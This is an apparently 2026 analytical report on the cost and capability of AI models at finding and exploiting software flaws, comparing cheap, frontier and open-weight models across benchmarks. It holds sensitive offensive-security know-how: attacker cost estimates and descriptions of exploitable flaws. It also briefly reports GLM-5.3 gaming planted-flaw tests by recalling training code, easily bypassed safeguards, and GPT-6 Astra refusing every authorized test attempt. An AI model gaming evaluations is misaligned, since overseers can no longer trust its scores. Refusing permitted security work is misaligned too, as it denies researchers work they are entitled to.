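Several research groups have since built systems that divide the work in the same way. *Revelio* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses inexpensive models to read every file and propose memory errors, even though many proposals will be wrong. For each of the most promising proposals, a stronger model then tries to write an input that triggers the error. The system reports an error only if AddressSanitizer or a similar tool detects it.

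*Revelio* found 19 unknown flaws, for about $300 in total, in seven projects that automated tools had fuzzed continuously for five to eight years. Seven of the flaws received CVE entries. On a benchmark of 100 projects, *Revelio* with two cheaper Claude models found 175 vulnerabilities, while Claude Code with the more expensive Opus 4.7 found 55 at a similar cost. *Revelio* can find only memory-handling flaws in code that a project's existing test programs reach.

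In *OpenAnt*, Korda and Evron (2026) look for a wider range of flaws, including missing permission checks. Their system first discards every function that outside input cannot reach, which cut 64,132 functions in eight projects to 2,281. A model then flagged 376 possible flaws. Requiring the model to work out a realistic attack on each left 190, and it reproduced 144 of those in automatically built test environments.

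| Campaign | Model bill | What counts as a result | Bill per result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBSD | under $20,000 | 24–48 findings (assumed) | at most $417–833 | Pesoli and colleagues |
| Seven heavily fuzzed projects | about $300 | 19 new memory flaws | about $16 | Hou and colleagues |
| Eight popular projects | $1,461 | 144 reproduced flaws | about $10 | Korda and Evron |
| – of these, Flowise | $229 | 64 reproduced flaws | about $3.60 | Korda and Evron |
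| – of these, OpenSSL | $443 | 1 reproduced flaw | $443 | Korda and Evron |

These results are not equivalent. Korda and Evron's model wrote the tests that its own findings had to pass, and they don't say how many flaws the maintainers accepted. None of the costs includes human work.

The last two rows are the most informative because the system and models were the same in both. Finding a flaw cost an average of $3.60 in Flowise, a tool for building AI applications, and over a hundred times as much in OpenSSL, a mature encryption library. Nearly three quarters of the total cost went to working out which code was exposed to attackers, which a project has to pay for even if no flaws turn up. So as defenders fix the flaws they find, each remaining flaw in the same code should cost more to find, even if token prices keep falling.

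Simple flaws in small packages are at the other extreme. *Taint-Style Vulnerability Detection and Confirmation for Node.js Packages Using LLM Agent Reasoning* (2026) reports average model costs of 9 cents per package and 5 cents per working exploit. These flaws let outside data reach a sensitive operation, such as a system command, without proper checks. A program can confirm one by testing whether an exploit works.

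### How attackers count

An attacker avoids C_R and C_T entirely, since they write no patch and need no maintainer to agree that the flaw is real. They also avoid much of C_V, because they can try a candidate on a private copy of the software and discard it if nothing happens, without asking an expert whether it is genuine. False candidates use some of the attacker's compute, but they don't use up volunteers' time or anyone's goodwill.

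The attacker may also need only one flaw. In the invented comparison, the cheap model with the automatic check gives an attacker about 28 candidates for $600, 8 of them real. If 4 of the 8 are exploitable and each attempt to write an exploit costs $100 in model use, the attacker needs about six attempts on average to produce one that works, for a total of roughly $1,200. A defender with the same tools pays $4,740 to confirm all 8, before fixing any of them.

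On a hard target, most of the money goes to building the exploit. At $1,000 per attempt, the same attacker would spend more than $6,000. Opus 4.6's two successes against Firefox cost about $2,000 each, and they worked only in a test environment without the browser's sandbox. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits when Anthropic repeated the test. If it used as many tokens as Opus 4.6, at five times the price, each exploit cost about $110, far less than Opus 4.6's $2,000.

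Carlini and colleagues report that an exploit for one known Linux flaw cost under $1,000 and an exploit for another cost under $2,000. They chose these two from 40 attempts, more than half of which succeeded, so counting the failures might nearly double the cost.

Attackers also get fewer usable flaws from the same search, because defenders can fix flaws that attackers can't yet exploit. Mythos Preview found many Linux flaws that a stranger could trigger over a network, but the system's other defenses kept it from exploiting any of them, even after several thousand scans.

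Defenders can test a flaw the way attackers do, by trying to exploit it. Anthropic's researchers might have assumed from reading the code that a standard protection made the FreeBSD flaw harmless, but the working exploit showed that the protection did not apply to that function. A failed exploit doesn't prove that a flaw is harmless, though, because a better model or a more patient attacker may succeed later.

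Attackers also compare the price of a flaw with the price of other ways in. Pesoli and colleagues point out that stolen passwords or a deceptive email can be cheaper and more reliable than a new exploit. They cite Verizon's 2025 figures, in which 20% of break-ins began with an exploited vulnerability and 22% with misused credentials. A criminal with a working password has little reason to spend even $1,200 on an exploit, but an intelligence agency that would otherwise pay a broker millions of dollars for a way into a phone can afford many failed runs.

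## Do cheap models find the same flaws as expensive ones?

Measured gaps between cheap and expensive models range from none to far wider than in the invented comparison above, where the expensive model found 20 flaws and the cheap one 8. In one web codebase, OpenAI's low-cost Luna model found more flaws than GPT-5.5, at about a ninth of the cost per run. In compiled Windows code, a later version of Luna found 4 flaws while the larger GPT-6 Sol found 116. The gap depends largely on the kind of code and on whether someone has already picked out the right piece of it to read.

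### AISLE's tests on isolated functions

On April 7, the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, AISLE published tests of eight cheap models on two of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. AISLE gave each model only the flawed function and some context, in a single call, with no tools and no way to run the code.

All eight models found the FreeBSD overflow, including GPT-OSS-20b, which cost $0.11 per million tokens. Seven of them miscounted the free space as 96 bytes instead of 88, but all eight rated the flaw's severity as high or critical.

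The OpenBSD flaw was much harder. It is in the code that handles selective acknowledgments, the messages a computer sends to confirm which pieces of data it has received. The code never checks that a reported range starts at a valid position, and it compares positions incorrectly when they are about two billion apart. An attacker can pick a number that passes two contradictory checks, which makes the code follow a null pointer and crashes the machine. Only GPT-OSS-120b worked out this whole chain. Kimi K2 worked out part of it. Qwen3 32B called the OpenBSD code "robust to such scenarios", although it had assessed the FreeBSD flaw well.

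Fort also gave more than 25 models a short Java program that looks vulnerable to a database attack but discards the attacker's input. GPT-OSS-20b and DeepSeek R1 correctly identified this, but every Anthropic model up to Opus 4.5 and nearly every version of GPT-5.4 raised a false alarm. So did GPT-OSS-120b, the best model on the OpenBSD flaw.

A reader then pointed out that GPT-OSS-20b still reported a vulnerability in the repaired FreeBSD function. Fort ran six models three times on each version. Before the repair, they reported the flaw in all 18 runs. After it, they still reported a flaw in 12 of 18, and GPT-OSS-120b was the only model that never did. At those rates, a report raises the odds that a function is flawed by a factor of only 1.5, so if one function in 1,000 has a flaw, a flagged function has about a 1 in 670 chance of having one. The models would probably report false flaws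 less often in ordinary functions, because this one closely resembles a flawed one.

AISLE designed these tests, and its product can run on many different models, so the company benefits if customers believe the choice of model matters little.

### Does isolating the function give the answer away?

The main objection is that Fort had already done most of the search. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, stresses that he did not show a cheap model finding the same flaws when simply pointed at a large codebase. Fort himself had described his tests as narrower than a search of a whole codebase.

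In *Needles and haystacks* (2026), Semgrep, which sells code-scanning software, repeated the exercise with less guidance. It asked three flagship models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) and two models it classed as open-source (DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3.6-plus) to find the vulnerability in the whole file. Each model tried eight times on each of the two flaws, for 80 runs in total. In 3 runs, the model listed the right function first. In 71, it listed some other supposed flaw first, though in 18 of those it mentioned the right function further down. The other 6 runs produced no answer.

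When Semgrep supplied only the flawed function, the three flagship models identified the FreeBSD flaw in all 24 runs, and Qwen did so in 7 of 8. The OpenBSD flaw remained hard to find. Opus and Qwen each identified all three of its parts in one of eight runs, and Gemini missed it every time.

So isolating the function accounted for much of the models' success in AISLE's tests. But the flagship models needed that help as much as the cheap ones, and on the OpenBSD file Qwen came closer than any flagship model. Semgrep used a plain prompt, did not test Mythos, and gave no costs, though it noted that ten runs of a model at a tenth of the price can still make financial sense.

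Three days earlier, in *System Over Model*, Fort had tried searching a whole codebase rather than isolated functions. His nano-analyzer puts every file through the same steps. A cheap model writes a short security briefing on the file, a second call looks for flaws, and further calls try to refute each finding. The only tool is a text search of the rest of the code.

Fort first tried it on the 1,653-line file that contains the FreeBSD flaw. Three of the models had also been in his earlier retest, where they caught the flaw in 9 of 9 runs and raised a false alarm on the repaired code in 4 of 9. With the whole file and the extra checks, they caught it in 6 of 9 and raised a false alarm in 1 of 9. Neither GPT-OSS-120b, at $0.04 per million input tokens, nor GPT-5.4, at $2.50, missed the flaw or raised a false alarm.

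Fort then ran GPT-5.4 nano over the whole FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files and 7.5 million lines. Hundreds of findings passed the automatic checks. He ranked them by confidence, reviewed the top 30 to 40 with coding assistants, and found several real bugs. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one in the same NFS code where Mythos had found its overflow. Another, a memory error about 26 years old, went to FreeBSD's security team, which had not yet judged its severity. All the tests, this scan and a scan of the OpenBSD kernel together cost less than $100 in model fees.

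In the scan, a very cheap model found real bugs without anyone choosing the functions, which answers part of the objection. But the scan does not show that cheap models find what Mythos finds. Fort did not count how many of the hundreds of findings were false, and detecting a serious flaw helps a defender only if the flaw ranks among the 40 that somebody reads. When he tried the scanner on a dozen OpenSSL flaws that AISLE had found earlier, it reliably detected only a handful.

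More thorough methods cost far more per file. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* reports that a second replication of Anthropic's findings cost up to $30 per scanned file. At that rate, scanning the whole FreeBSD kernel could cost about a million dollars, so someone would still have to choose which files to scan.

### Did Mythos find more, or did people search more?

In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) counted high-severity and critical CVEs at 21 notable organizations to measure how many flaws software makers were finding. The count rose to 142% above its 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May, or about 3.6 times the baseline.

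Spending rose at the same time. Anthropic had just offered up to $100 million in usage credits, and OpenAI's Daybreak program added to the total. With that money, the same organizations might have found many of the same flaws using older models. The jump in Firefox finds between Opus 4.6 and Mythos is hard to interpret for the same reason. To separate the effect of a better model from that of more spending, someone would have to spend equal sums on an old and a new model over the same code. Epoch AI found no public benchmark for finding flaws in source code that left the best models much room to score higher. It judged that Mythos Preview was very good at finding flaws, that earlier models had been too, and that the clearest improvements were fewer false positives and better judgment of severity.

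The program curl, which transfers data over the internet, comes closer to a controlled case because its maintainers had already run several AI scanners over the code. Mythos Preview found one low-severity vulnerability there, and Epoch AI counts four false positives alongside it. Stenberg (2026), who leads the project, adds in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* that the report described about twenty ordinary bugs very well. He says that each of the earlier AI tools had led to more fixes than Mythos Preview did, which he thinks is natural because they got to the easy bugs first.

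Epoch AI inferred that earlier models had already found everything in curl that Mythos could have found. Even if that is true, a single scan by Mythos, the strongest model of its day, probably left many flaws for others to find. In October, Stenberg (2026) announced in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* a release that would fix 22 flaws, one of them of high severity, a rating curl had given only twice since 2021. By November, according to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner*, the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026. Five of these were among the 45 that a new Anthropic scanning service had reported. Some of the flaws may be in code written after the Mythos scan, and Stenberg does not say which tools found the October ones.

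### What does the same money buy?

Starting in July, several groups published both what models found and what the models cost. None compared Mythos or GPT-6 Astra with cheaper models on equal terms, so the results mostly apply to models below the top tier.

*The History Is the Detector* (Wu, Eykholt and colleagues at IBM, 2026) offers the most direct test of many cheap runs against one expensive run. It turns the fixes for past CVEs into rules that mark suspicious spots in a program, then has a model judge each spot separately. In Pillow, a Python library for images, the rules left 8,115 spots to judge. One run of GPT-5.5 over them cost about $900 and reported 127 flaws. A run of GPT-5 mini cost about $161 and reported 134 on average. It repeated 78% of GPT-5.5's findings, while two runs of GPT-5 mini shared 79% with each other. On this task, switching between the two models changed the findings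 about as much as rerunning the cheap one did.

Ten runs of GPT-5 mini covered at least 97% of what GPT-5.5 reported, but together they cost $1,610. Five runs make a fairer comparison. They cost about $805 and would report about 208 different spots, going by Wu and colleagues' averages.

But nobody confirmed these reports, and more reports may not mean more real flaws. Pillow's developers later fixed 21 vulnerabilities that were already in that version. The rules passed only 5 of them on to the model. Across ten runs, the model reported 4 of those 5 at least once, but a typical run reported just one. The other 16 never reached the model, so neither more runs nor a better model could have caught them at that stage.

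*HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026), AISLE's own benchmark, compares ten cheap models with one another. The models received the files that contain 95 known flaws but weren't told what was wrong. Four runs of GPT-5.6 Luna, the best of the ten, found 65 flaws for $128. Twelve runs split among three cheap models found 70 for $66, because different models miss different flaws. AISLE's AI had already found all 95 flaws, so the benchmark leaves out whatever such systems tend to miss.

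The table compares two larger studies. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (Galea Curmi and Wilde, 2026) ran 24 model setups twice each on one TypeScript web codebase whose flaws were not yet public. The harness first picked out about 150 suspicious files. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models compiled parts of Windows without the source code. Each model had a debugger, tools for reading compiled code, and three million output tokens for each of twelve targets. A finding counted only if the model could use it to crash the system. Where the studies used different versions of a model, the table gives both.

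| Model | Web code: flaws per run | Web code: cost per flaw | Windows: flaws | Windows: cost per flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Sol (5.6 / 6) | 95 | $0.87 | 116 | $37 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 76.5 | $1.34 | 56 | $175 |
| Grok (4.6 / 4.7) | 80 | $1.52 | 25 | $165 |
| DeepSeek Flash (V4 / V4.1) | 58 | $0.10 | 19 | $11 |
| Kimi K3 | 83 | $1.09 | 15 | $165 |
| GLM-5.3 | 121 | $0.87 | 13 | $386 |
| GPT Luna (5.6 / 6) | 105.5 | $0.11 | 4 | $23 |

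In the web code, price predicted very little about how many flaws a model found. Luna found more than Sol at an eighth of the cost per flaw, and it also led on flaws that the review rated high or critical. The order changed in Windows, where GLM-5.3 found less than a quarter as many flaws as Opus 5, after finding 1.6 times as many in the web code. The two tests also used different methods, so the type of code may not explain all of this change. Even in Windows, Opus 5, the most expensive model, found half as many flaws as Sol and cost more than twice as much.

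Kim and colleagues gave the models equal token budgets, not equal dollar budgets. For the $4,318 that Sol's runs cost, a buyer could repeat DeepSeek's $208 campaign about twenty times. Nobody has tested whether that would close the gap, but the Pillow test allows a rough estimate. Ten runs together reported 1.8 times as many spots as an average run, and the estimated limit for endless repetition was about 2.25 times. If DeepSeek's repeats behaved the same way in Windows, they would level off at around 43 flaws, far short of Sol's 116. Longer runs don't look promising either, since DeepSeek found only 2 more flaws in the last third of its budget, while Sol found another 43.

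An attacker may need only one good flaw, and so might do better with the cheap model. Kim and colleagues checked which crashes still worked on a Windows version nine months newer, making them zero-days. Sol and DeepSeek each had four zero-days of the most serious kinds, which let an attacker run code on the machine or gain higher privileges. That comes to about $1,080 per serious zero-day for Sol and $52 for DeepSeek. The tie could be luck, because the numbers are small and each model ran only once per target. A defender who wants to remove as many flaws as possible still gets far more from Sol.

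The models also found largely different zero-days. More than one model found only 16 of the 70. The argument that defenders find whatever attackers find is therefore much weaker when the two sides use different models. Across 48 runs on the web code, Galea Curmi and Wilde counted 265 flaws. The best setup found 160 of them in two runs, and 38 were found by only one model.

### Which kinds of flaw separate the models?

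Nearly any model that reads a function can find a missing length check that is visible within it, like the one in FreeBSD. Nearly any model can also find many of the flaws in web applications. In Simecek and colleagues' benchmark, the median cheap model found 81% of the flaws in JavaScript, 63% in PHP and 31% in C, the language of most operating systems and encryption libraries. Even among flaws in login or permission checks, an average of eight of the ten models found each JavaScript flaw, compared with three for each C flaw. Simecek and colleagues suspect that the evidence for a flaw in web code usually lies within the file, whereas in C it often depends on what many other functions did earlier.

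Smaller studies of web code also find that paying more brings little or uncertain benefit. On short JavaScript samples, *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.7 at its maximum setting scored lower than Opus 4.6 at medium and cost 5.7 times as much, although the benchmark treats the findings of Snyk's own scanner as the right answers. *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026) tested models on WordPress plugins. Opus 4.6 led with a 63% detection rate, but no other model exceeded 50%, and the self-hosted open-weight models did about as well as the other frontier models.

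Permission flaws are harder to find when a model has to search a whole codebase. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* (2026) tested models on 144 confirmed flaws that let one user access another user's data. Opus 5 found 38.2% of them at $22.23 per run, GPT-5.6 Luna 34.5% at $3.35, the open-weight GLM 5.2 16.0% at $4.29, and DeepSeek V4 Flash 6.7% at $0.17. Two months earlier, Semgrep's *We have Mythos at Home* reported that GLM 5.2 beat Claude at the same kind of task, so rankings like these go out of date quickly.

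Mythos found only 13.9%, but that figure isn't comparable to the others because Mythos ran inside Anthropic's own scanning product, which looks for every kind of flaw, and Semgrep scored its findings by a different method. The harness alone could explain the difference, since GPT-5.6 Sol's detection rate varied 6.5-fold across three harnesses.

Almost every model fails on flaws in business logic, the rules an application is supposed to enforce. *Discovery or Memorization?* (2026) describes 160 attempts on ten such tasks with a larger budget than the usual $5 and 20 minutes. Eight succeeded, all by GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.4, and seven of the ten tasks remained unsolved. Five of the eight successes would have fitted within the usual limits, so the larger budget added only three. GPT-6 Astra refused all 20 of its attempts on policy grounds.

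Some flaws break a rule that spans many steps of a program, and every system can miss them. Wu and colleagues compared several systems on an old version of wolfSSL, an encryption library, using 64 vulnerabilities that its developers have since fixed. Their own system with GPT-5 mini found 33, OpenAI's scanner with GPT-5.5 found 22, and an Anthropic harness with Opus 4.8 found 15. The systems ran at their default settings, not on equal budgets, so the ranking may reflect the harness more than the model. Twenty-one of the flaws were not found by any system.

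Nine of the 64 were flaws that Mythos had found, and the other systems together caught eight of them. The one they missed could make the library use the same one-time number for two encrypted messages. This mistake appears only when one compares successive messages, not in any single line of code.

### Where in an audit does the price matter?

A good harness can make up for much of a weaker model's disadvantage in choosing where to look. Galea Curmi and Wilde compared a bare prompt with detailed instructions plus a map of which functions call which. Gemma 4 31B, a small open-weight model, rose from 13 to 25.5 flaws per run, while GPT-5.5 stayed at 80. Their scanner is open source, so attackers can use it too. SRLabs' *Beyond Fable* similarly found that open-weight models run on a company's own machines were almost as good as the best cloud models, but only with the right harness.

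The benchmark by Hou and colleagues, in which two cheaper Claude models beat Opus 4.7, supports the same conclusion. The cheaper models had a specialized harness and Opus had a general one, so the result compares whole systems and doesn't show which model is better.

A model can open the right function and still miss the flaw. In Windows, GLM-5.3 opened 113 of the 154 functions where some model found a flaw, but it reported flaws in only 13 of them. Opus 5 opened 90 and reported flaws in 52. For 77 of the 110 zero-day findings (which count a flaw once for each model that found it), another model had already looked at the same function and never reported anything there. In this compiled code, most of the difference between models came after they reached the function, in recognizing the flaw and producing a crash. For the FreeBSD overflow, by contrast, AISLE's critics were largely right that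 finding the right function was the hard part.

Expensive models have a more consistent advantage in the quality of their reports. This matters more to defenders than to attackers, because defenders have to pay people to check the reports. Cloudflare says that a model asked to find bugs will report some whether or not the code has any, but that Mythos Preview is a clear improvement because its findings more often come with working proof. In the Windows test, Sol and Opus 5 filed 31 reports that added no new flaw, 20 of which were valid duplicates. The other five models filed 55 such reports, 47 of which failed validation.

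In the web code, the August version of DeepSeek V4 Pro had the lowest share of false reports, at 5.5%. The share was about 6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, below 9% for a Qwen model with only 27 billion parameters, and 30% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. The harness also affects how many false reports reach the user. *Look Here, Then Decide* (2026) describes a test in which open-weight models on a single consumer graphics card found the target flaw but buried it in false positives, until a step was added to the harness to check whether an attacker could reach the code.

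Even the best model does not remove the need for people. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that the security startup XBOW found Mythos extremely strong at auditing source code but weaker at validating exploits. It also reports that software vendors got the best results when experienced researchers checked the findings.

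## How soon can attackers get frontier abilities cheaply?

Many cheap models can find flaws in at least some kinds of code, but an attacker also has to turn a flaw into a working exploit, and expensive models have had a clearer lead at that. In June, Epoch AI was unsure how much better Mythos Preview had become at finding flaws, but had no doubt that it was much better at exploiting them. As long as building exploits stays expensive or restricted, cheap detection favors defenders, because they can fix flaws that attackers can't use yet. How long this advantage lasts depends on how soon models that anyone can download gain the same skill.

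### How large was the lead in building exploits?

Epoch AI combined about fifteen security benchmarks, most of them tests of exploit building, into one index so that it could compare models that had not all taken the same tests. The best scores had risen in a roughly straight line since early 2025. Mythos Preview scored about what that line would have reached seven months later. The 90% confidence interval is 3 to 13 months, so the model was clearly ahead, but by an uncertain amount. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, also from April, was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5.

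Some observers had judged Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 equal. Epoch AI explains that several early comparisons used an unfinished version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5. Both models also scored near the maximum on many older benchmarks, which hid the difference.

Newer benchmarks are harder to max out. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports how Anthropic's models did on several. One of these, ExploitBench, uses 41 flaws, since fixed, in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' JavaScript code. The model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch for the flaw, and has 300 turns to build an exploit. A program then checks which of 16 capabilities the exploit achieves. These range from reaching or triggering the flaw to running any code the attacker likes in the V8 process, which in a browser is like taking over a whole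 tab.

Every model could trigger the flaws. Mythos Preview reached the highest capability for 21 of the 41 flaws, with up to six attempts at each. No other model in the same harness reached it for any flaw, but one other model reached it for two using a proprietary harness. Anthropic ran its own models, and the benchmark's creators verified the results.

ExploitGym is broader, with 898 already patched flaws in V8, the Linux kernel and other programs. Models get two hours per flaw, with some standard protections switched off. Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 cases, while Opus 4.6, released two months earlier, did so in 15. Many of these flaws can't be exploited to run code. After asking the benchmark's creators, Epoch AI assumes that about 65% can, which would mean Mythos Preview succeeded on 27% of the exploitable flaws.

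Cheng and colleagues also measured how much money models could steal in simulation from 12 smart contracts (programs that hold cryptocurrency) that thieves had robbed in 2026. Mythos Preview stole $35 million, $15 million more than the next-best model. Much of the gap arose because Mythos Preview was the only model to exploit all 12 contracts, and with so few contracts, a single large one can decide the ranking.

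The smart contract test requires the model to find the flaw, but ExploitBench and ExploitGym give the model the flaw. ExploitBench also supplies the patch, so its scores are the best guide to attacks on N-days. Those scores don't show whether a model could break into a fully updated computer without being given a flaw.

### How far behind are the models anyone can download?

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, measured how far leading open-weight models trail the frontier in cyber abilities. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the gap at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

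The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, from beginner to expert level, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Opus 4.6 from February. DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was five months older. The same models matched when they were given 20 times as many tokens and a larger set of tasks.

Open-weight models did worse on long attacks. AISI's simulated company network "The Last Ones" has about 20 machines, and taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert around 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. On average it got as far as Opus 4.5, which came out in November 2025, almost seven months before GLM-5.2. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and was not at the frontier even when it came out. AISI can't tell whether the models stall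 because they lack the skill for a particular step or because they can't sustain such a long task. AISI also treats this comparison as weaker evidence because it has far fewer networks than short tasks.

The open-weight models were much cheaper than the closed models they matched on the short tasks.

| | Opus 4.6 | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per solved short task | $15.17 | $6.12 | $12.50 | $0.28 |
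| Cost of one 100-million-token attack on a network | about $85 | about $46 | about $85 | $1.19 |

The costs per task compare each closed model with the open-weight model beside it only on tasks that both solved every time, so they show how cheap the easier work has become. For the price of one Opus 4.5 attack on the network, someone could run about 70 with DeepSeek, but the extra attempts help only if DeepSeek sometimes gets past the step where it usually stalls. AISI used the developers' list prices but ran the open-weight models on other hosts, so actual bills may differ.

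Extra tokens can make up for some of open-weight models' lag. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a Lyptus Research study of how long a security task models can handle, measured by the time it takes a human. The task length has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. Open-weight models trail by about 5.7 months too, so they handle tasks about half as long. But when the researchers gave GPT-5.3 Codex ten million tokens instead of two million, its limit rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5, an increase that would take about ten months at the recent rate of progress. If open-weight models benefit as much, an attacker who gives one a large token budget could match a closed model with a small budget.

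The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also judged GLM-5.2's security abilities similar to those of Opus 4.6. In October, GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, matched the scores that the best closed models had reached 6 to 7 months earlier on the same kind of security index, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. That lag is longer than the four months Epoch AI had found for general ability in May.

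The true gap may be larger than public tests suggest. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public and private benchmarks and found that the gap in general abilities was almost twice as large on the private ones. If the same were true of security, Epoch AI's estimate would be closer to a year. The analysis also notes that private tests may overstate the gap, because testers often rent open-weight models from outside hosts that may run them badly.

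### What did the release of GLM-5.3 change?

In the summer of 2026, open-weight models still looked weak at building complete exploits. AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, the predecessor of Kimi K3.1 Pro, on ExploitBench. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Kimi K3 completed none of the 41 exploits, while the best closed models completed about 20. CAISI called the evaluation preliminary. CAISI had also switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability.

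Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practice security tasks in controlled environments. Z.ai considered the model so capable that it held back the weights for two weeks and let only selected security partners test it. It then released the weights under a license that lets anyone use and modify the model.

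A month later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) published Anthropic's own tests in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*. They wrote that malicious actors now had access to models about as capable as Mythos Preview. They judged that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, could build complete exploits on its own, and that its safeguards were easy to bypass. CAISI, which has no competing product to sell, had already called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for security work on September 17. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and sells restricted access to its own strongest models, so it has an interest in how the public sees an unrestricted rival.

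The comparison with Mythos Preview rests partly on two counts that Blanco (2026) repeats in *GLM-5.3*. GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview did so in 56. The total of 410 would fit ten attempts at each of ExploitBench's 41 flaws. These are counts of successful attempts, so they can't be compared with the earlier 21 of 41, which is the number of flaws that Mythos Preview exploited at least once.

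The success rates are 12.2% and 13.7%. Each would have a margin of error of about three percentage points if all the attempts were independent, and the real margin is wider because ten attempts at the same flaw aren't independent. The difference is therefore well within chance, and the two models look about equally good per attempt. But the totals don't show how many different flaws each model can exploit. Fifty successes could come from ten successful attempts at each of five easy flaws, or from one or two lucky attempts at each of thirty. The distinction matters to an attacker who needs an exploit for one particular flaw.

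Z.ai reports higher figures, but they measure something else. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* gives GLM-5.3 54.4% on ExploitBench, against 78.0% for Mythos 5, Anthropic's top model at the time. According to Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, this score is the average share of capabilities the model reached on each flaw, counting everything it achieved across three tries. A model can score well on that measure while rarely completing an exploit. On ExploitGym, GLM-5.3 succeeded 130 times, compared with 247 for Mythos 5. If Z.ai used the same time limit as Cheng and colleagues, 130 is not far below Mythos Preview's 157.

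By Z.ai's figures, GLM-5.3 had roughly caught up with Anthropic's April model but not its June one. Z.ai reported better results for GLM-5.3 at finding flaws, about level with Mythos 5, according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*. This fits other tests, in which cheap models come closer to frontier ones at finding flaws than at exploiting them.

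GLM-5.3 came out two months after GLM-5.2 and uses the same base model. Japan's AI Safety Institute measured its ability to develop exploits at more than twice GLM-5.2's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

Exploits also became much cheaper. Anthropic found that GLM-5.3-Flash, a lighter model in the lowest price tier, built a reliable attack on Chrome for $20.40 in model fees, according to the French news site Le Fil IA (2026). If that covers only the successful run, it leaves out the cost of failed attempts, as the $50 figure for OpenBSD does. At a success rate of one in eight, for example, the expected cost would be about $160. That is still a small fraction of the $2,000 that each Firefox exploit cost with Opus 4.6 in early 2026, though the targets and conditions differed. Epoch AI paid more, roughly $1,000 per exploit, to build Firefox exploits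 with GLM-5.3 from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped.

GLM-5.3 was less impressive in long attacks. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security firm Irregular tested it on 13 simulated break-ins, each requiring many dependent steps. GLM-5.3 completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Irregular first saw this kind of progress in closed models with GPT-5.2, from December 2025, which suggests a lag of about eight months. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) notes that GLM-5.3 still trails the leading models. On the same benchmark, Mythos Preview completed 29.2% of its runs and Mythos 5 completed 36.7%. GLM-5.3 completed 23% of the scenarios at least once, but its share of successful runs may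 be much lower.

Irregular also found a reason to distrust some scores for finding flaws. When it planted flaws in open-source code, GLM-5.3 often recalled the original version from its training, and this contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Closed models did the same. Recalling the original helps a model find a planted flaw because it can compare the two versions, but this should help much less with the flaws attackers look for, which were in the original all along.

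The estimates of the lag vary with the task.

| Test | Open-weight model | Closed model or level it matched | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short security tasks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | 4 months | AISI |
| Short security tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5 | 5 months | AISI |
| Exploits per attempt | GLM-5.3 | Mythos Preview | under 5 months | Blanco |
| Length of task | Open-weight models in general | Closed frontier | 5.7 months | The Decoder |
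| Combined index | GLM-5.3 | Closed frontier | 6–7 months | Epoch AI |
| Attack on a simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | almost 7 months | AISI |
| Multi-step break-ins | GLM-5.3 | GPT-5.2 | about 8 months | Pogorelec |

Attackers seem to wait about five months for a cheap model that can write an exploit for a known flaw, and perhaps eight months for one that can carry out a whole break-in without help. In May, Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic predicted that models at the level of Mythos Preview would become widely available in 6 to 12 months, but by Anthropic's assessment the first one came after about three.

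### The next ability to spread

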